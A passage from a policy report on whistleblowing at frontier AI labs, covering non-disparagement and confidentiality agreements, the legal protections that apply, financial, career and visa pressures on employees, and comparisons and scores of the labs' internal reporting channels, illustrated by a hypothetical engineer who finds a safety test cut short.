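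McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could say they had signed one. But the agreement Neel Nanda signed when he left in mid-2022 explicitly required both sides to keep its "terms and existence" confidential. McCandlish then clarified that he wasn't denying that Anthropic had used secret non-disparagement agreements, only saying that everyone was now free to disclose them. He said Anthropic would still honour its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements.

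Nanda's case differed from OpenAI's in important ways. He received cash for signing and had no equity to lose, so he could have refused and kept everything he had already earned. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. His clause bound both sides and left him free to report crimes and regulatory breaches and to make a protected disclosure under British whistleblowing law. Anthropic also released him from the non-disparagement and secrecy terms when he asked. In hindsight, he still thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak. He turned out to have little to complain about, but until his release nobody could have told from his silence whether he had a serious complaint.

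Meta has gone further and enforced such a clause, though not over AI. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir in March 2025. Meta relied on the non-disparagement clause in her 2017 severance agreement, and an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. It still sold widely, but she couldn't freely discuss it. She testified to a Senate subcommittee in April.

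### What the law already forbids

American law restricts these agreements only where they would block particular kinds of reports, by making them unenforceable or forbidding employers to use them.

Rule 21F-17 is one federal limit on these contracts. Another is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which protects someone who gives a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The National Labor Relations Board also held in 2023 that an employer breaks labour law merely by offering ordinary workers a severance agreement with sweeping non-disparagement and confidentiality terms. That ruling offers weaker protection because labour law excludes supervisors and managers, and the Board often reverses itself when its membership changes.

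California goes further by barring employers from adopting any rule or policy that stops staff reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of law to a government agency. Since 2022, a separation agreement that restricts what someone can disclose about workplace conditions has had to state that they may still discuss unlawful acts in the workplace, and must give them at least five business days to consider the terms. OpenAI's seven days would roughly have met that minimum, but its release lacked the required statement and expressly preserved only disclosures about sexual harassment or abuse, along with labour rights that no contract can waive. California also forbids employers to demand a release in exchange for wages already due, though whether equity units count as wages is a difficult question.

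Since January 2026, SB 53 has barred frontier AI developers from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with power to act on it. This protection does not cover reports to the press.

These laws do little to protect criticism of lawful conduct. Suppose the engineer resigns and her lab offers three months' extra pay for a promise not to disparage it, with all the wording that California requires. She accepts, and a year later wants to publish an article arguing from public documents that the lab tests its models too briefly. No statute clearly protects her, because brief testing may be legal. The first principle of the 2024 letter would protect her only if her lab had adopted it. Bullock and Arnold observe that OpenAI's promise not to enforce its old terms left other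 labs free to write similar ones.

### Why an unenforceable clause can still silence people

Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a lawsuit can discourage a whistleblower even if the lawsuit would fail, so a former employee may not want to test a clause she is sure is void. OpenAI's release made the threat worse by sending disputes to private arbitration and making the loser pay the winner's legal costs. If the engineer's lawyer thought there was a one-in-ten chance that an arbitrator would enforce the clause, the expected loss on her $750,000 of vested equity would be $75,000, before legal fees. She would gain nothing personally from the article, and many sensible people in that position would stay quiet.

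Research on non-compete clauses, which forbid people to join a rival employer, suggests that unenforceable contract terms often deter people. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed 11,500 American workers and found that those who had signed a non-compete often gave it as a reason for turning down a competitor's job, even in states that don't enforce these clauses. People usually give up more by turning down a job than by not writing an article, so void promises not to criticise may deter at least as many people.

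Secrecy clauses make the problem worse because they stop people from discussing their agreements with each other. An employee breaks the agreement just by asking a former colleague whether the company ever enforces it.

These contracts can also silence people for reasons other than fear of a lawsuit. A former OpenAI employee who now works at METR wrote under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They had wanted a reputation for keeping promises, so that labs would trust them with confidential information. They had since received legal advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable, but a court ruling that the clause was void wouldn't entirely remove that motive. It helps more if the company explicitly releases people, as Anthropic did with Nanda, or never asks for the promise.

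### Drawing the line

Labs have good reasons to keep some things confidential. Rivals could copy their methods, and thieves could use security details. Confidentiality also makes outside scrutiny possible, because a lab won't open its systems to evaluators who might publish everything they see. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have cited the risk to trade secrets as an argument against laws containing whistleblower protections. That argument supports limits on who may receive sensitive information, but not a ban on showing it to regulators.

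The case for non-disparagement clauses is much weaker. Defamation law already deals with false statements of fact, and confidentiality clauses already deal with secrets, so a non-disparagement clause mostly adds a ban on honest opinions and on true statements about public facts. Employers say that disgruntled former staff can do a lot of damage, and that it is hard to reply without exposing private personnel matters. An ordinary company may reasonably pay to avoid such criticism, but a frontier lab that asks the public to trust its safety work has less excuse. Secrecy clauses are defensible when they cover the amount of a settlement, but not when they hide the fact that someone has promised not to speak.

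Three invented clauses show where the difficulties lie. The first seems acceptable:

> You will not disclose trade secrets, security details or information that could help someone misuse our models. No agreement with us prevents you from telling a government agency, without notifying us, about a suspected violation of law or a serious danger to the public, or from keeping any award you receive.

This clause would let the engineer take her complete logs to California's Attorney General but not give the attack scenarios to a newspaper, which few people would want her to do. The words "any agreement" also avoid the weakness in OpenAI's release, whose exception didn't clearly cover the confidentiality agreement that staff had signed when they joined.

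A second clause would be void in its most important uses:

> You will not communicate with any government agency about the company without the prior written consent of its general counsel.

A contract that forbids criticism or disclosure violates SEC Rule 21F-17 to the extent that it bars reports to the SEC, and California law to the extent that it bars reports of suspected violations. SB 53 would also prohibit such a contract for the safety staff that law protects. The contract might be enforceable against some complaints about lawful conduct, but a responsible lab would not want to rely on that.

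The third is doubtful, and something like it is probably the most common:

> You will not disclose any non-public information about our business, including our policies, procedures and staffing, except where the law gives you a right that cannot be waived.

Much of this is enforceable, and the exception at the end keeps it from directly conflicting with the statutes. But an engineer would need a lawyer to tell her which rights can't be waived. OpenAI's release defined proprietary information in similarly broad terms, listing "operational procedures, staffing, practices" and even "philosophies". Under that definition, even the fact that the test ended on day six is proprietary. The former employee at METR thought that such confidentiality agreements held back more safety criticism than non-disparagement clauses did, because they cover anything a person saw at work. OpenAI and Anthropic have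 both removed non-disparagement terms, but doing so leaves the confidentiality restriction in place. OpenAI cited rules of this kind when it dismissed Korbak and his two colleagues.

A lab could remove much of the doubt by naming the information that needs protection and the bodies that staff may always approach. It could also let staff correct its public statements without going outside the lab. The same former employee liked an idea, credited to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which a lab marks certain statements and lets employees anonymously attach caveats that the public can read. If the engineer's lab had marked its claim that it had completed the pre-release evaluation, she could have added that the cyberattack test ran for six days out of twenty, and the lab could have explained why.

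## Money, career and immigration pressures on employees

If the engineer's lab let staff take concerns to any government agency and released everyone from old promises not to criticise it, she could report, without breaking a contract, that the cyberattack test stopped on day six. She would still have to consider her pay, her next job and her friendships at work, and a colleague from abroad might also risk having to leave the country.

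### Equity, share sales and stock-market listings

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026), an analysis of the federal bill of that name, cites self-reported figures in which the median total pay of Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. The figures are approximate because people choose whether to report their pay, but they are close to the salary and grant invented for the engineer.

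The unvested equity that a dismissed employee loses can grow quickly in value. A grant is usually a fixed number of shares or units, so if the lab's share price had tripled since the engineer joined, her unvested $450,000 would now be worth $1.35 million. Another employer would have no duty to make up the loss.

The timing of share sales matters too. Someone who expects one in March has a reason to put off an awkward question until April.

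Plans to go public add to this pressure. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning in September 2026 to list on the stock market within a year. A listing lets staff turn their shares into money they can spend, usually after a lock-up of some months when they may not sell. A warning before the lock-up ends could lower the share price for the engineer and her colleagues. Afterwards, she could sell her vested shares on an exchange without the lab's cooperation, which would make speaking a little easier. The run-up to a listing is therefore the worst time for her to speak financially, although it is also when information about a shortened test would be most useful to investors.

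### A worked example

Consider a more senior researcher at the same lab, who has $3 million of unvested equity and earns another $0.5 million a year in pay. Suppose that reporting a danger to a regulator carries a 30 percent chance of dismissal, and that dismissal would cost her all the unvested equity and one year's pay. Her expected loss is:

0.3 × ($3 million + $0.5 million) = $1.05 million

The pending federal bill would entitle a worker who proves retaliation to double back pay, meaning twice the pay she lost. For one year that comes to $1 million. If she would win such a case 40 percent of the time, the remedy is worth, on average:

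0.3 × 0.4 × $1 million = $0.12 million

That covers about 11 percent of her expected loss. If the court also counted the lost equity and doubled it, the remedy would be worth $0.84 million. Even without doubling, back pay that included the equity would be worth $0.42 million, so whether the court counts the equity matters more for her than whether it doubles the award.

The law on damages for lost equity is unsettled. Gitau and colleagues explain that courts have sometimes allowed such damages but have also called the losses speculative, and that one court recently held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages. They want the bill to mention equity explicitly. They argue that the uncertainty most affects senior staff, who are often best placed to notice a problem.

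The numbers in this example are invented, and it assumes she finds no comparable work for a year. If she found an equally paid job after six months, with a new grant worth $1.5 million, her expected loss would halve to $0.525 million. But the expected loss understates the risk for someone whose wealth is nearly all in one company. Many people would give up more than $1.05 million to avoid a 30 percent chance of losing $3.5 million, for the same reason they insure their houses.

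### Future employers and legal costs

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and many of their staff know each other. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) suggests this may make the social consequences of whistleblowing worse in AI. Even without a written blacklist, a hesitant reference from a former manager may be enough to keep a whistleblower from being hired. The federal bill would forbid blacklisting, but to use that protection, she would first have to find out why a rival company had turned her down.

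Labs compete hard for staff. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. A rival might be glad to hire someone who had embarrassed a competitor, or it might worry about what she would report next. Its decision probably depends on how scarce her skills are. A famous researcher can risk speaking out more easily than an engineer who maintains the testing systems, even though the engineer is the one who sees the job logs.

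Going to court is slow as well as expensive. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson et al., 2025) describes the case of John Barnett, who reported safety problems at the aircraft maker Boeing. The federal agency handling his retaliation complaint took nearly four years to investigate it, and another three years passed before lawyers questioned him under oath. He died by suicide on the third day of questioning. Few cases end so terribly, but any employee who sues may have to live on savings for years while the company pays its lawyers out of revenue.

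The engineer may not know at the start whether the law covers her. SB 53 protects staff who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the blog OnLabor, points out that it is unclear which employees fit that description. The engineer keeps the testing systems running but doesn't assess the results. Lawyers could argue either way, and she would have to decide whether she was covered before any court did.

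Dismissals also affect the employees who remain. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that this sends a message to everyone still at the company. Colleagues who can't tell a fair dismissal from an unfair one may be equally frightened by both, whatever OpenAI's motives were.

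### Work visas

Many frontier lab employees are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, most commonly the H-1B for skilled workers. Since 2017, a federal regulation has given those who lose their jobs a grace period of up to 60 days, or until their authorised stay ends if that is sooner. Within that time, they generally need a new employer to file a petition for them, or another lawful basis for staying. The government can shorten the period, and immigration rules change often, so an employee should check the current rule with a lawyer before relying on it.

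If interviews at another lab take five weeks of the sixty days, the new employer has less than four weeks to prepare and file its petition, and it may want a reference from the old employer. Some visas are even less flexible, such as the L-1, which is for staff who transfer within the same company and can't be taken to a rival. Gitau and colleagues add that dismissal can erase years of progress towards permanent residence. For someone with children in an American school, losing that progress may matter more than losing equity.

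The federal bill forbids several kinds of retaliation but does not mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose that withdrawing a worker's sponsorship because of a protected disclosure should count as retaliation. A worker with a credible case, and documents showing the disclosure and what the employer did next, would receive permission to work and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. The protection would depend on filing a complaint rather than winning it, because a worker might have left the country before the case was decided. Beri and Baker suggest giving whistleblowers from abroad S visas, which the United States grants to foreign witnesses who help law enforcement.

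Someone facing dismissal for poor work could misuse the first proposal by making a weak complaint to gain two more years in the country. The documents would show that the dismissal followed the disclosure, but not that the disclosure caused it. Still, an occasional undeserved stay would do little harm, since the person would only go on living and working in the country. A law that protected a worker's job but left her visa at risk would not reassure her much.

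### Loyalty and the argument for staying

If only four people read the engineer's job logs and she reports what she saw, people will ask the other three why they said nothing. One of them may be a close friend, and another may have hired her. The company's defenders can also say, sometimes truthfully, that she has hurt people who were trying to fix the problem quietly.

Some employees stay because they think they can do more good inside. The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews in 2026 with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report on the series, Neel Nanda put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more. He said he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. But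 Jeffrey Ladish had left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. The interviewers found people through their own contacts, and safety teams were overrepresented, so the series can't show how common either view is.

Nanda's argument is sometimes right. If the engineer resigned, the lab might replace her with someone who never looked at the logs, whereas by staying she might get the next test run in full. But staying also pays best, and the same argument can excuse silence about almost anything, since there will always be another test to protect. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told the interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

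An employee can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her speak out. She can also speak out without giving up her job. Nanda signed the 2024 letter and gave this interview while working at Google DeepMind, though neither required him to reveal a secret.

### What AI workers say they fear

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. 54 percent said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent mentioned fear of losing equity or vesting.

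The 82 percent figure covers "AI workers", a much wider group than frontier lab staff, and the wording combines safety with other matters, so it doesn't measure how many frontier lab staff are hiding dangers. Someone who kept quiet about an inflated accuracy figure in a sales presentation would count the same as someone who kept quiet about a cancelled cyberattack test. The reasons for keeping quiet are more informative than the percentage. If workers fear blacklisting about as often as they fear losing equity, a law that only compensated them for lost pay would leave much of the problem in place.

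Evidence from the labs is thinner. Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous survey of AI employees by AIWI, which then had a different name. One respondent expected official reporting channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another believed that going to the government would have breached a confidentiality agreement. The first remark also appears in AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, so the two documents should not count as separate evidence. These quotations describe some employees' fears but can't show how common they are.

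No policy can easily remove the fear of subtle consequences. OpenAI's policy usefully recognises that retaliation can include deliberately isolating someone. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition, and a manager who marks the engineer down after a complaint can describe the low rating as performance management.

AIWI and Coventry University are running a better survey, which invites staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer anonymous questions about barriers to speaking up and the channels they know of. To keep out impostors without collecting names, AIWI includes small factual questions that only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI has promised a report, but it will still have to account for the fact that people with strong feelings are more likely to respond, while the most frightened may not trust any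 survey.

### Thirty whistleblowers in other industries

Beri and Baker instead studied people who had already spoken out. They drew thirty cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from fifteen industries. Beri typically spent one and a half to three hours on each case, using interviews and reputable news reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and what happened.

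Many findings are ranges because the sources were incomplete. At least 17 of the thirty (57 percent) suffered retaliation, and the share would be 67 percent if everyone with missing information had too.

| What Beri and Baker recorded | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motives | 87% or more |
| A grudge among the motives | 33% or more |
| Money among the motives | 27% |
| Some form of retaliation | 57–67% |
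| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to the person's career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to the person's career | 17–30% |
| Known to have sought anonymity | 13% |

Whistleblowers like to present themselves as principled, so there is reason to doubt the figure on motives. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and considering what the whistleblower stood to gain. Motives also overlapped, and a whistleblower with a grudge can still be telling the truth.

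The sample has serious limits, which Beri and Baker mostly acknowledge. They selected only people whose warnings became well known, and successful anonymous sources rarely become famous whistleblowers, so the figure on anonymity is not very informative. The retaliation figure could be too high, because cruel treatment makes a case more memorable, or too low, because obscure whistleblowers may suffer more when no reporter is watching. Even if the thirty were representative of all whistleblowers, the sample is so small that 17 cases out of thirty would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 39 to 73 percent.

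The study is also weakest on the question that matters most here, which is what keeps people silent. At least 43 percent of the thirty whistleblowers feared retaliation, at least 47 percent worried about the social consequences, and at least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act, but all of them eventually spoke. Beri and Baker also took notes on colleagues who kept quiet, but did not publish them separately because they were too sparse and imprecise. The data therefore leave out employees who stayed silent, whose fears may have been stronger.

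### Advice, defence grants and cash rewards

The cheapest remedy is early legal advice. AIWI recommends that insiders talk to a specialist lawyer even before they raise a concern internally, because the order in which they act can affect their protection. It points them to lawyers who work for free and offers defence grants for AI whistleblowers. These grants can pay legal bills but are unlikely to make up for losing $3 million of equity.

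An employee may also need to know whether her worry makes technical sense. AIWI's *Third Opinion* lets her send a question anonymously online, help choose independent experts, and discuss the question with them without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask whether six days of testing is ever enough to rule out a dangerous cyberattack capability. If the experts said it sometimes is, she might ask her manager about the results before suspecting that testing was cut short to meet the launch date. But they couldn't tell her what had happened at her own lab.

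Cash rewards are more controversial. Beri and Baker recommend a reward programme for AI like the SEC's. They argue that it should pay whistleblowers a larger share of the penalties than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent, unless the penalties are very large, because lab employees may be giving up lucrative careers. They also cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing.

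Critics worry that rewards will attract weak or mercenary claims. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, or roughly one for every 530 tips. This ratio is only a rough guide to the sifting involved, because awards usually follow older tips and an unrewarded tip isn't necessarily false. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little harm to compliance as long as they rarely succeed. They are right about the incentive to obey the law, but even an unsuccessful tip can take up an agency's time and force a lab to defend itself. They recommend ample staffing for this reason, and report criticism that the SEC has too few people.

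Another objection is that financial rewards may displace moral motives. Beri and Baker call the experimental evidence on this conflicting. They cite a study of people who had sued drug companies under a law that entitled them to 15 to 25 percent of whatever the government recovered. These whistleblowers named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. That is somewhat reassuring, but people who have received large payments have a particular reason to claim such motives.

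A reward tied to the size of a penalty also gives an insider a reason to wait while the violation grows. If the engineer reported on day seven, the lab could resume the test and might owe nothing. If she waited until the model was on sale and the false report was public, the penalty and her award could both be larger, but the public would already have been exposed to the model. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and an AI programme would need the same power.

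Penalties may also be too small to fund useful rewards. Even with double back pay, the senior researcher in the worked example faces an expected loss of $0.93 million. If her report had a 40 percent chance of leading to a penalty, she would need an award of about $2.3 million to break even. At the SEC's maximum rate of 30 percent, the penalty would have to be nearly $8 million, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. If the danger she reported was lawful, there would be no penalty to share. Most whistleblowers seem to have moral motives, so an award could still help someone who was nearly ready to speak, but awards this small wouldn't persuade anyone who cared only about money.

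### Staff who have spoken anyway

These pressures have not silenced lab employees altogether. Many signed public letters in 2026. When the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic that September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", staff at several labs met privately and organised. Six people told The Irish Times that some were urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards.

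High pay can discourage employees from speaking out, but it can also help them do so. The engineer might be able to live on her savings for a year or two, while an office cleaner who found the same logs could not count on that. Staff also have some power over their employers. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that labs are afraid their own staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep talent. He thinks pressure on labs has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it.

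This is good evidence that money doesn't silence everyone, and a reason for caution about treating the worked example as a prediction. But most of these employees were giving an opinion about the pace of AI development, often alongside many others, at a time when Altman and Anthropic's chief executive were also calling for caution. A lab would look foolish if it dismissed hundreds of people for agreeing with its chief executive. The engineer has a specific, embarrassing fact that only a few people could have revealed, so she doesn't have the protection of being one of many.

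The reaction to Coxon's resignation also suggests that outsiders had been missing much of what employees were saying among themselves. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat. "It's just public-facing now."

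## Reporting inside the company, up to the board

Most people who find something wrong at work tell someone at work first. This makes sense for the engineer because her lab could restart the cyberattack test the same afternoon. An internal channel is any route inside a company for raising a concern, from talking to a manager to calling an anonymous hotline. Whether she should trust her lab's channel depends on details such as who reads the report, whether the board sees it and what she hears back.

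### How a report moves through a company

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns was the most comprehensive from any frontier lab in January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), so it is a good one to examine in full. The current version (OpenAI, 2026) separates "misconduct" from "AI safety concerns". Misconduct covers breaches of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of the rules on developing and testing AI safely. Safety concerns cover possible harm from the company's technology, such as noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework and gaps in launch processes.

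An OpenAI employee can report misconduct to her manager, HR, Legal, the Compliance team, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that has run since April 2024. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or a policy. The investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. Barring extenuating circumstances, the employee gets an update within thirty days, and later hears as much about the result as OpenAI thinks privacy and the law allow.

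OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally and doesn't treat its review of them as a formal investigation. It prefers staff to raise them in ordinary meetings, and otherwise to take them to Compliance, which also runs the hotline. Compliance consults subject experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It only tries to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may close the matter if it concludes that they are.

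At a lab with these rules, the engineer's wording could determine how her report is handled. If she reports that someone may have deliberately broken the framework, an investigator should pull the job logs and question whoever stopped the test. If she reports only that the test was too short, Compliance might find that the launch team knew this and had decided to go ahead. She can't know whether anyone acted deliberately until someone investigates. She would do better to report possible misconduct, because OpenAI asks only for a reasonable belief that misconduct "may have occurred".

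The lighter treatment makes sense because researchers often disagree about how much testing is enough, and a formal investigation of every disagreement would make people afraid to make decisions. But whether the lab kept a written promise to test for twenty days is a question of fact, and it deserves an investigator even if nobody meant to break the promise.

OpenAI says it can't see the technical traces (metadata) that might identify the sender of an anonymous hotline report. Compliance can also send questions back through the hotline, and the reporter can answer without giving her name. The October 2024 version of the policy (OpenAI, 2024) prohibited staff from trying to find out who had sent an anonymous report, but the 2026 text contains no such rule.

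The engineer should also be careful with evidence. The 2026 policy lists taking documents out of the company's systems as theft "unless protected by law". If she copied the job logs to her home computer in case the lab deleted them, she could be accused of misconduct. A lawyer could tell her what she may keep.

### When the board sees it, and when the chief executive is the subject

Compliance may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious misconduct, and may refer a safety concern to the Safety and Security Committee. In both cases, people who work for management decide whether the directors hear about it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in November 2025 that whistleblowers could submit reports to a board member or board committee, but the policy it adopted two months later doesn't list the board as a recipient. AIWI also found no way for someone who disagrees with the outcome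 to appeal to the Safety and Security Committee.

This matters most when the report is about the chief executive. OpenAI's conflict-of-interest check would presumably keep the chief executive from handling the report, but the investigator would still be looking into the person at the top of their own chain of command. AIWI notes that the policy doesn't commit to a separate escalation process for misconduct by senior leaders.

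Anthropic names an alternative recipient for reports about one senior person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. That officer, who was Jared Kaplan when the company published the procedure, receives reports that Anthropic has breached its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president, who was then Daniela Amodei, the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. She might handle a complaint about him impeccably, but an employee making one would probably rather write to a director with no family tie to him.

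A lab could solve much of this by having an outside firm run the hotline and send any report that names a senior leader straight to an independent director. The directors would need their own budget for lawyers and technical experts. Otherwise, the person explaining the job logs to them might answer to the chief executive.

### What each lab has disclosed

Outsiders know much less about the other labs' channels. The table's entries for Google DeepMind and xAI come from the companies' own answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the entry for Meta comes from the institute's summer 2025 scores.

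| Lab | Scope | Who receives reports | Independent of the legal department? | Do breaches of the safety framework count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Breaches of law or policy | Manager, HR, Legal, hotline | No | Yes, as breaches of company policy |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | The same, plus Compliance and security investigators | Partly; Compliance coordinates, but Legal still receives reports | Yes, with a formal investigation if intentional |
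| Anthropic, 2025 | Breaches of its safety framework only | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president | Apparently, but the officer is not neutral | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Law, safety framework and wider safety concerns | Board, ethics officer, compliance, legal, HR, outside party | Unclear | Yes |
| xAI | Breaches of law | Manager, HR, legal | No | Not explicitly |
| Meta | General misconduct | Several channels, including an anonymous one | Unclear | No explicit protection found |

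The table doesn't show one gap in OpenAI's 2024 policy. Staff could report a breach of safety policy, but OpenAI sent concerns about "business or policy" choices, including launches, to the teams responsible for those choices. An engineer who objected to an early launch might have had her complaint sent to the people who had moved the launch up. The 2026 policy improves on this by having Compliance review such concerns first.

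Anthropic's published procedure is narrower. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it leaves out breaches of law and other misconduct, which Anthropic handles under policies it had not published. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside hotline provider, and research partners seem to be able to use it too. A procedure designed for the safety framework helps an engineer because the person who receives the report should know what the framework requires. But that person is also in charge of following the framework, and may be reading a complaint about their own work.

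Google DeepMind told the institute that its policy was public and linked to Google's general code of conduct, and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. It claims the firmest deadlines of any lab, with an acknowledgement within seven days, an update within thirty and an outcome within ninety, after which a reporter may go to regulators or other outside parties. The rules behind that claim are internal, so outsiders can't check the wording. xAI's answers are harder to reconcile. It said its whistleblowing function could independently investigate senior management, but the function belongs to the compliance and legal department, and reports go to managers, HR or company lawyers.

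Among the Chinese labs in the survey, Z.ai preferred not to answer the questions about whistleblowing.

### The campaign to publish the policies

AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025 with the support of more than 35 signatories. AIWI found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had all disclosed that they had whistleblowing policies, but only OpenAI had published its policy.

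AIWI's *AI Companies* separates publishing a whistleblowing policy (Level 1 transparency) from publishing its results (Level 2), which would include the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, complaints of retaliation, and how many reporters have since left the company. None of the six companies published these results, whereas 54 percent of the seventy Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

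One company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that AIWI had offered the company help before and after the launch. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately, so the public has only AIWI's account of the dispute.

Labs have no obvious good reason to keep these policies private, since they describe procedures that wouldn't help a rival build a better model. When the Future of Life Institute asked labs to explain their secrecy, xAI left the space blank. Publication also lets staff read the policies without their managers finding out. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone had taken training on the company's internal whistleblowing process.

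Anthropic's partial policy had brought the count to two of six by January 2026. The Information wrote that the two companies' publications could put pressure on the others, but none appears to have followed. When reporters asked Google in November 2026 about a clause barring staff from criticising it, the company still referred only to "dedicated internal channels". No company has reached Level 2, although Anthropic has committed to monitoring its channel and to internal and external reviews. Anthropic also once gave METR some informal information about how much staff used the channel. Regular figures would be much more useful, though they would need careful interpretation, because a lab that received no reports in a year might have no problems, or its employees might not trust the hotline.

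### How the Future of Life Institute scored them

In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, scored seven companies' whistleblowing arrangements on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. The items fall into five groups, and a company's overall score is the average of its five group averages. For comparison, the institute also scored ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems, on the items that aren't specific to AI.

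| Group of items | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI | Google DeepMind | ISO 37002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | 6.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| Protection from retaliation | 4.0 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| Investigations | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| Governance and quality checks | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| AI safety provisions | 4.3 | 4.5 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.5 | n/a |
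| **Overall** | **3.56** | **2.44** | **2.44** | **2.32** | **1.54** | **8.35** |

DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) scored zero overall. Every company scored zero on the right to appeal the result of an investigation.

The overall scores hide large differences. Anthropic and Meta tie at 2.44, but Meta scored zero on AI safety, while Anthropic scored badly on ordinary matters such as acknowledging reports. Without the AI group, which is also left out for the ISO standard, Meta rises to 3.05, close behind OpenAI's 3.38, and xAI falls to 1.40. The AI group should matter more to an engineer worried about a cyberattack test, and the other groups to an employee reporting fraud.

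xAI's score of 6.0 for AI safety provisions is doubtful. In the institute's survey that November, xAI ticked only "violations of applicable laws" when asked which concerns its policy explicitly covered. It left unticked breaches of its own safety framework, and also misleading statements to regulators or the public, an area in which the institute had given it 10 out of 10 a few months earlier. The policy may have changed in between, or one of the two sources may be wrong. Without the text, nobody outside can tell.

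A similar problem affects the next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). In the summer, no company scored above zero for protecting staff who responsibly go to the media after other channels fail, but by November three had scored 10. In answer to a question that mentioned accredited journalists, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all told the institute that they broadly protected external disclosure. But OpenAI's explanatory note referred only to government agencies, and its 2026 policy treats unauthorised media leaks as misconduct. That policy mentions protected public disclosure only in a country appendix describing European law. If the institute relied on the companies' answers, its scores were probably too generous.

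The 2025 scores also predate the policies that OpenAI and Anthropic have since published. For example, OpenAI scored zero for acknowledging reports within seven days, but it now aims to acknowledge them within two. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gives more recent grades for governance and accountability: B for Anthropic, C for OpenAI, C- for Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta and F for xAI. The order is plausible, but grades this broad are weak evidence about the quality of each company's hotline.

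### The case for reporting inside first

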